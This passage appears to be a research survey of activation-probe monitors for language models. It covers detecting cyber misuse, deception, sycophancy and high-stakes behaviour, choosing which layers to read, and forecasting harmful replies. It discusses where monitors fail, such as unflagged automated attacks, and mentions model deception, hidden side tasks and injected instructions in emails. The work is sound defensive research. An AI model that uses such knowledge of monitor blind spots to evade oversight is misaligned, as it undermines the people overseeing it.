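*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research newsletter, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems that run a probe first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by its own models also starts with activation probes, which sit below a reviewing model, an investigative agent and human responders.

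### A recurrent state, updated at every token

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its model Beam, and compares it with earlier designs much as this table does.

| Design | Token scorer | How it combines tokens | Unit of each training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Linear | Rolling mean or exponential average | Turn |
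| Google's probe (Kramár and colleagues) | Small neural network | Attention in short windows, then maximum | Conversation |
| OpenAI's activation classifiers | Small neural network | Attention that fades with age | Turn |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Small neural network | Recurrent state | Chunk |

Iris reads one layer at every token. A small network compresses the 5,120 numbers of the reading to a vector z(t) of 64, which then updates a state u of 128 numbers. The update is a minimal gated recurrent unit, whose standard form is

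u(t) = (1 − g(t)) × u(t−1) + g(t) × c(t).

The unit computes a candidate state c(t) and a set of gates g(t), each between 0 and 1, from z(t). A gate near 0 keeps the old value, and a gate near 1 overwrites it. A linear classifier then turns the state into a score. An exponential average is the special case in which every gate is fixed at α. Because Iris learns its gates, it can retain information about a suspicious request through thousands of routine tokens and discard it when something relevant changes.

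#### Training on chunks

Alfano and colleagues trained Iris on 52,387 conversations, with a median length of 18,600 tokens. Some came from real use, some from outside vendors, and some from an automated attacker that tried to get Beam and other models to carry out cyberattacks.

A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each with one request, action or explanation. It then answered a series of policy questions about each chunk, using only the conversation up to that point. If the answers did not settle whether a chunk was harmful, the model left it unlabelled. This gave more than a million labelled chunks. A chunk can include both a harmful command and the reasoning that leads to it, so an alert during the reasoning counts as correct.

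The loss for a chunk with label y is a weighted average over its tokens:

loss = Σ w(t) × error(s(t), y), where w(t) ∝ exp(s(t)/η).

The error is the usual penalty for a wrong classification. With a small η, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring token. In a harmful chunk, training therefore raises that token's score without requiring every "the" and comma to score as harmful. In a harmless chunk, it lowers the score most likely to cause a false alarm.

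#### Detection results

Alfano and colleagues set thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations in a validation set, and tested the monitors on 6,282 new conversations. The table also gives a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to 10 per cent and is rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Partial AUROC, chunks | Partial AUROC, conversations |
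|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (recurrent state) | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Full attention over earlier tokens | 95.5% | 16.0% | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Single-token neural network | 83.3% | 8.7% | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention pooling | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| Kimi K3, reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 0.781 | 0.910 |

The probes recognise harmful conversations about equally well, but they differ considerably in how well they locate the harmful part. Attention pooling is the worst at locating it, probably because it averages over all the tokens so far, so an earlier harmful passage can keep the score high and a new one is diluted by thousands of old tokens. On single requests from a separate test, which have no long history to average over, attention pooling did at least as well as Iris, with a partial AUROC of 0.873 against 0.867.

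The comparison with Kimi K3 needs some caution because Iris was trained on a million labels produced with the same policy and procedure as the test labels, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that answered one prompt per chunk. On the single requests, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers had a higher partial AUROC than Iris.

Iris flagged 10.8 per cent of the chunks labelled harmless but only 5.4 per cent of harmless conversations, because most of those flagged chunks were in harmful conversations. It flagged 21 per cent of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8 per cent in wholly harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged chunks from the harmful conversations, and many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. In others, the state may have stayed high after the harm had passed.

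A stricter threshold is costly. When the target was 1 per cent of harmless conversations, Iris caught 65 per cent of harmful chunks.

#### False alarms in ordinary use

The test set includes many difficult security conversations. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, Iris flagged 0.56 per cent at the looser threshold, and attention pooling flagged 1.62 per cent. If false alarms had accumulated independently over tokens, the monitors would have flagged nearly all of the longest sessions unless the rate per token was extremely low.

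Even a false-alarm rate of 0.56 per cent is high when misuse is rare. Iris caught 94.1 per cent of the harmful conversations in its main test. If both rates held in ordinary traffic and one conversation in a thousand were harmful, there would be about six false alarms for every true one. This is a good reason to send alerts to a second stage even when the first stage is accurate.

### Labels for conversations and labels for chunks

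Alfano and colleagues also trained pairs of recurrent probes that differed only in their labels. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels, and the other from a single label per conversation, which was positive if any part was harmful. They repeated this at three learning rates.

The conversation labels worked slightly better for detecting harmful conversations, with partial AUROCs of 0.950 to 0.960, compared with 0.939 to 0.947 for chunk labels. They were much worse than chunk labels for finding harmful chunks. For requests, the scores were 0.596 to 0.654 with conversation labels and 0.889 to 0.900 with chunk labels, and the gap was nearly as large for the model's own actions and replies.

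The loss probably explains both results. Each harmful conversation has one label, so a high score anywhere in it satisfies the training objective. The loss does not penalise the probe for also scoring the user's greeting, a refusal or an unrelated task as harmful. The probe can also rely on clues such as an aggressive tone or a typical jailbreak format, which help to identify a harmful conversation but do not show where the harm is. The test for conversations uses the highest score in each one, so the probe was trained on almost exactly the task being tested.

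With chunk labels, the harmless parts of a harmful conversation become negative examples. If the model refuses an attack and then fixes an ordinary bug, the probe's score has to rise at the attack and fall during the bug fix. This is harder than classifying the conversation as a whole, and some clues that help with whole-conversation classification now cause errors on the harmless chunks.

Which labels to use depends on what follows an alert. Whole-conversation labels are cheaper and slightly better for choosing conversations for human review or accounts to suspend. The monitor needs chunk labels to block one command, or to steer one reply and then let the agent continue. A designer who wants both loses little by choosing chunk labels, which lowered partial AUROC by at most 0.017 for conversations and raised it by at least 0.21 for chunks.

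### When the alerts arrive

Iris was better at recognising harmful requests than harmful assistance. At the looser threshold, it caught 94.7 per cent of harmful request chunks and 92.4 per cent of harmful assistance chunks. At the stricter threshold, it caught 71.4 and 62.3 per cent. Kimi K3 had a wider gap in the same direction, so the use of activations is not the main cause of the gap. A request often states its purpose, while the command that carries it out may look like routine administration.

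Alfano and colleagues tested Iris on recordings of successful attacks by Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had succeeded against Beam in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts. Iris flagged 1,171 of these successful attacks before the answer began and another 24 during the answer. If Iris had been active and every alert had stopped the attack, the success rate would have fallen from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, or to 0.72 per cent counting only the alerts raised before the answer.

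In this test, reading the answer added very little. But Shade never received feedback from Iris, so it was not adapting its requests to evade the probe. Gray Swan tested 88 harmful behaviours, and for 16 of them at least one successful attack went unflagged. An attacker who learned which requests get through could reuse them, and readings from the answer might then matter more.

Alerts often came later in the main test set. Of the 2,828 harmful conversations, Iris first raised an alert:

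- before the first harmful chunk in 279 (10 per cent);
- within that chunk in 1,586 (56 per cent);
- after it in 795 (28 per cent);
- never in 168 (6 per cent).

Iris therefore flagged the first harmful chunk in at most 66 per cent of harmful conversations, although it caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks overall. The test set has about nine harmful chunks per harmful conversation, so the later ones dominate the average, and by then the state has accumulated more evidence. Recall on the first harmful chunk matters more for a monitor meant to prevent harm. Some of the early alerts may be false alarms that happened to occur in a harmful conversation rather than successful forecasts.

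### What it costs to read every token

The Iris probe performs about 688,000 arithmetic operations per token. Beam uses 23 billion parameters per token, which takes roughly 46 billion operations, so the probe adds about 0.0015 per cent to the arithmetic. The effect on a working server is much larger, because the server also has to move readings to the probe, schedule the extra work and wait for the result.

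Alfano and colleagues measured this with Beam running on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users, and released each token only after its score had arrived. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8 per cent and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU for the probe alone, total output fell by only 0.6 per cent, but output per GPU fell by about 20 per cent. Sharing is therefore cheaper unless the operator has other uses for the fifth GPU's spare capacity.

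Khatri gives a simple formula for a monitor that makes the model wait:

added time per token ≈ number of readings × (time to copy one reading + time to score it).

In Khatri's tests with GPT-2 on a laptop processor, a small neural-network probe took about 0.16 milliseconds per reading. Eight readings added 1.28 milliseconds to each generated token, or 2.7 per cent of the time the model needed to produce it. Khatri did not measure the delay on a GPU, where the model generates each token much faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of that time.

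A monitor can avoid the delay by scoring tokens in the background, but it may then fall behind. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per reading as the model took per token. Making the model wait for the probe cut output by 53 per cent, while letting the model continue meant discarding about half the readings. The effect of losing readings depends on the pooling rule. A mean over half the tokens may be almost unchanged, but a maximum can miss the one passage that would have triggered the alarm, and a recurrent state receives a sequence with gaps that were absent from its training data.

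## Which layers should a monitor read?

Each extra layer a monitor reads adds computation at every token, so many designers use only one, usually near the middle of the network or somewhat later. This rule of thumb is reasonable, but the best layer also depends on the task, the token and the model.

### Why the middle layers are the usual choice

A token's vector starts as an embedding that depends only on which token it is. After one or two layers, it still mostly reflects that token and simple facts about its neighbours. Recognising harmful intent usually requires combining information from many words, and recognising a false claim usually requires facts the model learned in training, so both take more layers.

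The model multiplies the last layer's output by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. The final layers mostly affect which token the model picks, and what they add can obscure information that is irrelevant to that choice.

In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) show that the best layer depends on how much the model has to infer. They trained probes at every layer of seven models to tell whether a sentence was about the near or the distant future, always reading the last token. Some sentences stated the time, as in "this afternoon" or "in five years". Others only implied it through an activity, such as paying seasonal bills or developing an estate plan. The table gives the depth of the most accurate probe as a fraction of the network's total depth.

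| Model | Time stated | Time implied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.14 | 0.33 |

In every model, the best layer came later when the time was only implied. The best depth showed no clear trend with model size, even within the Qwen3 family. All the best probes were about 99 per cent accurate, so tiny differences could move the peak by several layers. A steadier measure is the variance between the two classes divided by the variance within them. It peaked between 19 and 33 per cent of the way through every model and then declined. Gupta and Shenk suggest that the final layers may suppress information about time because they specialise in predicting the next token, but they did not test this directly.

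A late layer can still be the right choice if the monitor is meant to predict something about the next token. The refusal probe of Yin and colleagues, for example, read the last layer just before the answer, when the model is about to begin either a refusal or a reply.

### Where the rule fails

*Beyond Liars' Bench* tested the rule on deception in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Boxo and colleagues had earlier found that deception probes were near chance in early layers, best in the middle and slightly worse towards the end. The new study therefore compared layers 20 and 66 per cent of the way through the model. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic-regression probe.

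| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper layer was better for the first two kinds of lie and much worse for the third. At both depths, the probe usually ranked the fourth kind below honest replies. Probes trained on that test set had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.95, so both layers contained information that could separate the cases. Those probes read a follow-up question instead of the reply, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the main problem was what the original probe had learned. The study also tested only two depths, so a layer in between might work for more of the tests.

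*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that layers close to the output worked best overall for detecting malicious prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. It compared five layers, from 19 to 31 of 32, always testing on a dataset left out of training. At the fifth token from the end of the prompt, accuracy on a set of instructions hidden in other text was 7 per cent at layer 19, 14 per cent at layer 25 and 63 per cent at layer 31. But layer 19 did best on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. Accuracy was measured at a fixed threshold, so a very low figure may mean that the threshold was wrong for the new dataset, not that the layer lacked the information.

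The best layer also depends on the token. At layer 27, moving from the fifth-from-last token to the last lowered accuracy on one set of malicious emails from 84 to 24 per cent, but raised it on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 45 to 65 per cent. A designer who changes the token therefore has to compare the layers again. Natarajan and colleagues found that layer explained only 2.7 per cent of the variance in one model's deception probes, but this finding covers three layers, none of them early.

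### Three behaviours in one model

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared deception, high stakes and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, using the same procedure for each. The deception data were the instruction pairs described earlier, and the high-stakes data were the conversations that McKenzie and colleagues had generated with GPT-4o. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the sycophancy examples, a professor states a belief and the assistant either repeats it or gives the true answer.

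They fitted directions by logistic regression and by difference of means (one average reading minus the other). They used each method with last-token and mean pooling, and also trained a logistic-regression probe with attention pooling, making five probes. To choose a layer, they ran a difference-of-means probe with mean pooling at all 32 layers and took the earliest layer that reached the highest cross-validated AUROC. For steering, they chose the five neighbouring layers where adding the direction had the largest total effect.

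| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | AUROC in cross-validation | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

Bajwa and Poesio argue that detection moves to later layers as the behaviour becomes more complex. A deception probe has to detect a single contrast in the system prompt, while a sycophancy probe has to relate the reply to the truth of the user's claim. The deception result only weakly supports this argument, because every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996. The selection rule chose layer 12 partly because it picks the earliest of tied layers. A probe at layer 19 or 20 might have worked equally well for all three behaviours.

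The next table gives AUROCs on data outside the training distribution. The first two columns are deception tests, the third uses real conversations labelled by stakes, and the fourth tests sycophancy about arithmetic.

| Probe | AI Liar | Roleplaying | Anthropic-HH | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
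| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Sycophancy is the only behaviour for which a last-token probe did best on the unfamiliar data, probably because of the format of the replies. Both versions begin with the same words, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in", and only the country at the end differs. Averaging over the reply dilutes that difference. The attention probe can learn to avoid this, and in one example it put 38 per cent of its weight on the repeated answer. For high stakes, the probes that used every token did better, as McKenzie and colleagues had also found.

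The two deception tests also differ in format. AI Liar, which has only 54 examples, resembles the training data because its honest and deceptive versions differ only in the system prompt. In Roleplaying, the replies themselves differ, and no probe did well. None of these probes would be a usable monitor at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per example, where the best recall was 8 per cent on Roleplaying, 7 per cent on Anthropic-HH and 20 per cent on arithmetic.

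The study covers one fairly small model, run at reduced numerical precision, and it used one type of probe to select the layers for all the others. This matters for sycophancy, where Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 19 using a mean-pooled probe, but a last-token probe then did best there. They also did not check whether their sycophancy probes were merely detecting that the reply repeated the user's words. In 29 per cent of the candid training examples the user was right, so the honest reply also repeated the user's words.

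Studies of a larger model used shallower layers relative to its depth. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read layer 22 (28 per cent of the way through) for deception, and McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 (39 per cent) for high stakes. The corresponding figures for the 8B model were 38 and 63 per cent. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models may represent such properties earlier, but the groups also chose their layers by different criteria.

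They also attribute their lower scores to model size. Their attention probe scored 0.755 on Anthropic-HH, while McKenzie and colleagues' scored about 0.96. But when McKenzie and colleagues tested the same probe on models of 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, its AUROC rose only from 0.887 to 0.913 and 0.916. Size alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of about 0.2, and differences in training data and layer choice may account for much of it.

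### The best layer to read is not always the best to edit

For high stakes and sycophancy, steering worked best nine or ten layers before the layer chosen for detection. To measure it, Bajwa and Poesio gave the model a transcript without the behaviour, added the direction to the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the behaviour was present. If D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

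effect = [D(steered) − D(without behaviour)] / [D(with behaviour) − D(without behaviour)].

An effect of 1 means that the steered transcript gets the same answer, on average, as one that really shows the behaviour.

Causal attention probably explains why the steering layers are early. The model gives its answer at a later token, so an edit to the transcript's tokens at layer 20 can affect the answer only through attention heads in later layers. If the heads that gather evidence about the transcript are in earlier layers, the edit can't change what they gather. A probe can be placed after those heads because it reads the transcript's tokens directly. Bajwa and Poesio did not test this explanation.

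Their measure also concerns how the model judges a transcript, not how it behaves. When the steered model wrote its own replies on the unfamiliar deception and high-stakes tests, another model's ratings of its behaviour changed little. On arithmetic, one setting of the difference-of-means direction raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. The same setting made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, and it lowered the coherence of the replies to 4.2 out of 10.

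In the temporal study, the order was reversed. The two classes were furthest apart at 19 to 33 per cent of the model's depth, before the layers that used the information. To find those layers, Gupta and Shenk replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output for a sentence about the distant future, and recorded how much the model's output changed. The components that mattered to the output had an average depth of 48 to 65 per cent. The studies measured different things, but together they give no reason to expect reading to work best either before or after the layers that use the information.

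Gupta and Shenk also ranked the attention heads by how well a probe could decode the time from each head's output, and separately by the effect of replacing that output. When the sentences stated the time, the top ten heads in the two rankings had no overlap in six of the seven models and shared one head in the seventh.

The low overlap between the top tens is less striking than it sounds, because two unrelated rankings of N heads would share only 100/N heads in their top tens on average. That is about half a head in the smallest grid, which has 208 heads, and 0.06 of a head in the largest, which has 1,600. Probes on the typical head were also 93 to 98 per cent accurate, so small differences decided the probe ranking. The correlations across all heads are better evidence, and they were only 0.04 to 0.31 between measures of encoding and measures of use. Heads that encode the time well are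 therefore not especially likely to be the ones the model uses, but nothing suggests that they are less likely to be used than other heads. In Pythia-12B, the two sets of heads largely agreed when a lower threshold defined which ones mattered.

Gupta and Shenk intervened on whole layers, changing only the component of the residual stream along the average difference between near-future and distant-future activations. In Llama-3.1-8B this had almost no effect on the output at any layer, although probes there were over 99 per cent accurate. The researchers say they cannot yet tell whether the model uses another direction or the experiment had a scaling error. Until someone repeats the experiment, it does not prove that the model ignores the information.

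### One layer or several

A monitor can avoid choosing a single layer by reading several. The simplest method averages the scores of separate probes. A learned head can instead give each probe its own weight. The designer can also join the readings into one long vector and train a single probe on it. If that probe is linear, its score before the bias is

w · [h(t, 1), …, h(t, L)] = w₁ · h(t, 1) + … + w_L · h(t, L).

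A linear probe on the concatenated activations of all layers has the same form as a weighted sum of single-layer probes, but training fits all its weights together, so it can use differences between layers. For example, if w₂₀ = −w₁₂ and all the other weights are zero, the probe scores only what layers 13 to 20 added. Separately trained probes cannot learn to combine layers in this way. The drawback is a much larger input, with 131,072 numbers per token in a model with 32 layers and vectors 4,096 numbers wide.

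In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) compared probes that read one layer, at 80 per cent depth, with probes that read all layers concatenated. They trained the probes on 600 examples per dataset to predict whether a safety classifier would label a model's reply unsafe. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

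| Probe and dataset | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.961 |
| Linear, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Small neural network, BeaverTails | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| Small neural network, Toxic-chat | 0.835 | 0.729 |

Reading every layer made almost no difference to the linear probe and made the neural network much worse. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger input may need different regularisation, the penalty that discourages a probe from fitting noise. With only 600 examples and so many inputs, overfitting is a plausible cause. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector with a smaller input. It selects safety-related neurons in each layer, weights the layers by usefulness, and passes only those neurons to a neural network.

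*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found a small but consistent gain from reading all layers instead of the best single layer. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 85.5 to 86.3 in a Llama model, from 85.0 to 86.3 in Mistral-7B and from 88.5 to 89.3 in OLMo2-7B. The best single layer was identified in hindsight, so a designer who had to choose one in advance would probably gain more from reading them all. Reading eight layers gave most of the improvement with a quarter of the storage.

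*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for joint reading. It tested deception probes trained on about 153,000 conversations, all reading six layers between 30 and 90 per cent of the model's depth. Two of the methods averaged separate single-layer probes, leaving out any layer whose training loss was 0.6 or higher. Guessing gives a loss of about 0.69, so this removes only layers that barely beat chance. The other two methods read the layers together. One joined the layers' readings at each token and compressed them, and the other was a small transformer with attention across both tokens and layers.

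On agents carrying out hidden side tasks, both joint probes had an AUROC of 0.98 in Kimi K3, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes and 0.94 for the averaged neural networks. In the other large models, the four designs were within 0.05 of one another. The gain in Kimi K3 could come from extra tokens rather than from how the layers were combined, because the joint probes read many tokens and the averaged ones read only one near the end. None of the four was a single-layer probe, so the experiment doesn't show how much reading six layers improves on reading one.

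Reading several layers may help a monitor keep working after the model changes. Bakker and Louizos describe each example by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, either at one layer or across several joined together. They trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the model on refusals without updating the probes. Ordinary single-layer probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 AUROC on average. Single-layer probes based on angles lost 0.065 to 0.130, while a probe based on angles across six layers lost at most 0.012. Combining layers seems to have mattered, since using angles at a single layer did not help. However, the single-layer figures average over good and bad layers, and the study did not include a six-layer probe on the raw activations.

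With a few hundred labelled examples, a linear probe on one well-chosen layer looks hard to beat. Reading several layers jointly becomes more attractive when the training set is large and varied, or when the model will change often.

### The error from choosing the best layer

Many reported scores for a "best layer" are too high because the researcher used the same data to compare every layer and to score the best one, so some of that score is luck.

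Suppose all 32 layers of a model are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.85, and the test set has 150 harmful and 150 harmless examples. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.022. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 would exceed the true value by about 2.07 standard errors on average, or 0.046. In practice, the layers share the same examples and much of the same information, so their errors are correlated. If every pair has a correlation ρ, the expected excess is roughly

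2.07 × standard error × √(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, the error is about 0.015, which is larger than the differences between the linear probes in Bakker and Louizos's comparison. Trying several token positions as well adds more candidates, which increases the error.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not correct for choosing the best of many layers. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call tools, gives an interval for each layer's accuracy but warns of this limitation. It trains the probes on one part of the data, picks the layer using a second, and uses neither for the final test.

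*LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), which probes whether a document is relevant to a search query, follows a similar procedure. It groups examples by query and language, then uses 60 per cent of the groups for training, 20 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing, so the probe is not tested on queries it saw in training. It scores the selected probe once on the test data. A safety dataset that contains several rewordings of one harmful request also needs to keep them in the same part of the split.

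Choosing a layer on training data keeps test scores free of selection error, but the chosen layer may still be a poor one. Bajwa and Poesio chose theirs this way, but their deception examples were so easy that ten layers almost tied, so the ranking was little help in choosing a layer for harder data. It would be better to choose the layer on one unfamiliar dataset and test it on another.

When several layers are nearly tied, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single best layer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find a run of neighbouring layers within one standard error of the best, then fixes that range before any further experiments. The ranges differed in position and width across models, so the range has to be found again for each new model.

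## Can an early reading forecast what the model will do?

An agent that reads an email telling it to forward a customer's passwords is in a dangerous situation whether or not it obeys. A probe that recognises such emails will give equally high scores whether the agent goes on to leak the passwords or refuses. On a mixture of malicious and ordinary emails, the probe will still appear to forecast leaks well, because nearly all leaks follow malicious emails.

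In *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a linear probe on a model that operates a computer separated attacked screens from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But the label recorded only whether an injected overlay was present, so the score is not evidence that the model recognised the instructions as malicious or would follow them.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example how differences in task difficulty can inflate a failure predictor's AUROC. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90. Within either task it is exactly 0.5,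 because every attempt gets the same predicted risk.

In general,

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC between tasks,

where w is the share of comparisons in which the failed run and the successful run come from the same task. In the example w is 0.18. In the researchers' main benchmarks it was below 0.001, so the pooled figure reveals almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell which attempt at a task will fail.

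### What a forecast has to beat

A forecast of harmful behaviour needs at least three baselines:

- The majority outcome. If 98 per cent of replies are safe, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 98 per cent accurate.
- The prompt's topic. This baseline gives every request about, say, weapons the same risk, namely the rate at which such requests have led to harm before.
- The text so far. A classifier reads the same prompt and partial reply as the model, and learns from the same outcome labels as the probe. If it does equally well, the probe may still be cheaper, but it gives no earlier warning than the text does.

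A good text baseline can be hard to beat. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained networks to predict the average activations over a model's answer from activations on the prompt. Activations from Qwen2.5-7B predicted the answers of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B almost as well as those models' own activations did. The networks had learned each target model's tendencies from its past answers but had no access to its internal states on the new prompt, so most of what they could forecast followed from the prompt and those tendencies. Oldfield and colleagues' reruns supported the same conclusion.

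### A forecast from the first token

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the activations after a reply's first token to try to forecast whether the whole reply would be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answered prompts from five safety datasets. Three other models judged the finished replies, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed.

ForeSight first fits a linear classifier at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keeps the numbers in the reading that get the largest weights. It then groups the numbers that rise and fall together, averages each group, and joins the averages from all the layers. A small neural network makes a forecast from these combined averages. On one dataset, these steps reduced 92,160 numbers to 648 and raised accuracy.

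The table compares ForeSight's accuracy with the majority baseline. Gaps of two or three points mean little, because the baseline is calculated from all the labelled replies and ForeSight's accuracy is measured on a smaller test set.

| Dataset and model | Safe replies | Harmful replies | Majority baseline | ForeSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 269 | 159 | 62.9% | 79.1% |
| S-Eval, Llama-3.1-8B | 553 | 239 | 69.8% | 76.7% |
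| WildJailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B | 353 | 153 | 69.8% | 76.5% |
| CatQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 152 | 256 | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| HarmEval, Qwen3-8B | 458 | 9 | 98.1% | 98.9% |

ForeSight clearly beats the baseline on the first dataset but only barely on CatQA. In the last row, Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 83.1 for ForeSight and 49.7 for a text classifier trained on the same labels. These scores are consistent with an F1 averaged over the two classes on a test set of 94 replies, only one of them harmful. If so, the 33-point gap would come from ForeSight catching that one reply, with one false alarm, while the text classifier labeled every reply safe.

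The text classifier was also limited because it received only the first ten tokens of the reply, without the prompt. The other text baselines were general-purpose models and safety classifiers that, according to the researchers, received the prompt as well but were not trained on these outcomes. No text baseline had both the prompt and this training, so the comparison cannot show that the activations contain more information than the text.

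Some of ForeSight's mistakes suggest that it was detecting the situation in the prompt rather than forecasting the reply. Wang and colleagues describe false alarms in which a sensitive prompt led to a safe or evasive reply, and suggest that early activations overemphasise the prompt's risk. Role-play and hypothetical framing caused the opposite error, leading ForeSight to forecast harmful replies as safe.

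They also tested whether the model uses what ForeSight reads. They kept the first token fixed and moved its activations away from the harmful direction, and the share of harmful replies fell from 79 to 70 per cent. Using a random direction lowered it to 74 per cent, so only about four points of the drop are specific to the harmful direction. For 25 prompts that had led to harmful replies, they also resampled the first token until the forecast was low. This produced a low-risk first token for 21 of the prompts, and 17 of the new replies were safe. But they did not compare this with generating a new reply without the forecast, which can also change the outcome.

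It is also unclear how much the first token adds to a reading at the last prompt token. ForeSight's classifier was less accurate at the last prompt token, but it was trained on first-token readings, so the drop may only reflect testing it at a different position.

### Safe beginnings and unsafe endings

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that reads three layers and produces ten scores at every token. Eight scores classify the user's request as safe or as one of seven kinds of risk. The other two estimate how unsafe the reply is so far and the risk of hallucination (false or unsupported content).

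To test whether the unsafety score predicts harm, Ant Group collected 500 prompts, each with the beginning of a reply that was still safe. The researchers recorded the score at the last token of each beginning and sampled eight continuations of each, which a separate safety classifier judged. The share of unsafe continuations was about 2 per cent in the lowest-scoring group, 43 per cent in the highest-scoring group and 12 per cent overall.

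These replies contained no harmful text yet, so the score cannot have reflected any. It could still have reflected only the danger of the prompts. The researchers took 350 of the cases from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones, so such a score would also have risen with the unsafe rate. Comparing several safe beginnings for the same prompt would control for this. Even in the highest-scoring group, most continuations were safe, so a monitor that stopped every such reply would cut off more safe replies than unsafe ones.

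In a further experiment, Ant Group chose 16 prompts with safe beginnings from which three to five of eight continuations had been unsafe, so that either outcome was plausible. From each, the researchers sampled 24 different 64-token passages, recorded the score at the end of each passage, and sampled eight continuations from there, for a total of 3,072 continuations. They then discarded the branches with the highest scores.

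| Branches discarded | Unsafe continuations among the rest |
|---|---|
| None, or a random selection | about 76% |
| Highest-scoring half | 53% |
| Highest-scoring 90% | about 22% |

Discarding the half with the worst actual outcomes also left 53 per cent, so the score did as well as possible at that point. For the rate to fall from 76 to 53 per cent, about 99 per cent of the continuations in the discarded half must have been unsafe. The outcome was therefore almost settled in half of the branches by the end of the 64 tokens, which explains why the score did so well. Some of those 64-token passages may already have contained harmful text, since Ant Group had established only that the text before them was safe. The score is evidently useful for choosing between branches, but it may partly be detecting harm that has already begun.

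### Forecasts during the reasoning

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to predict the probability of a behaviour instead of a single outcome. It studied six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obedience to injected instructions, in four reasoning models. After each sentence of a response, the researchers sampled ten continuations and used the share that showed the behaviour as the label. The probes read a middle layer at the end of each sentence.

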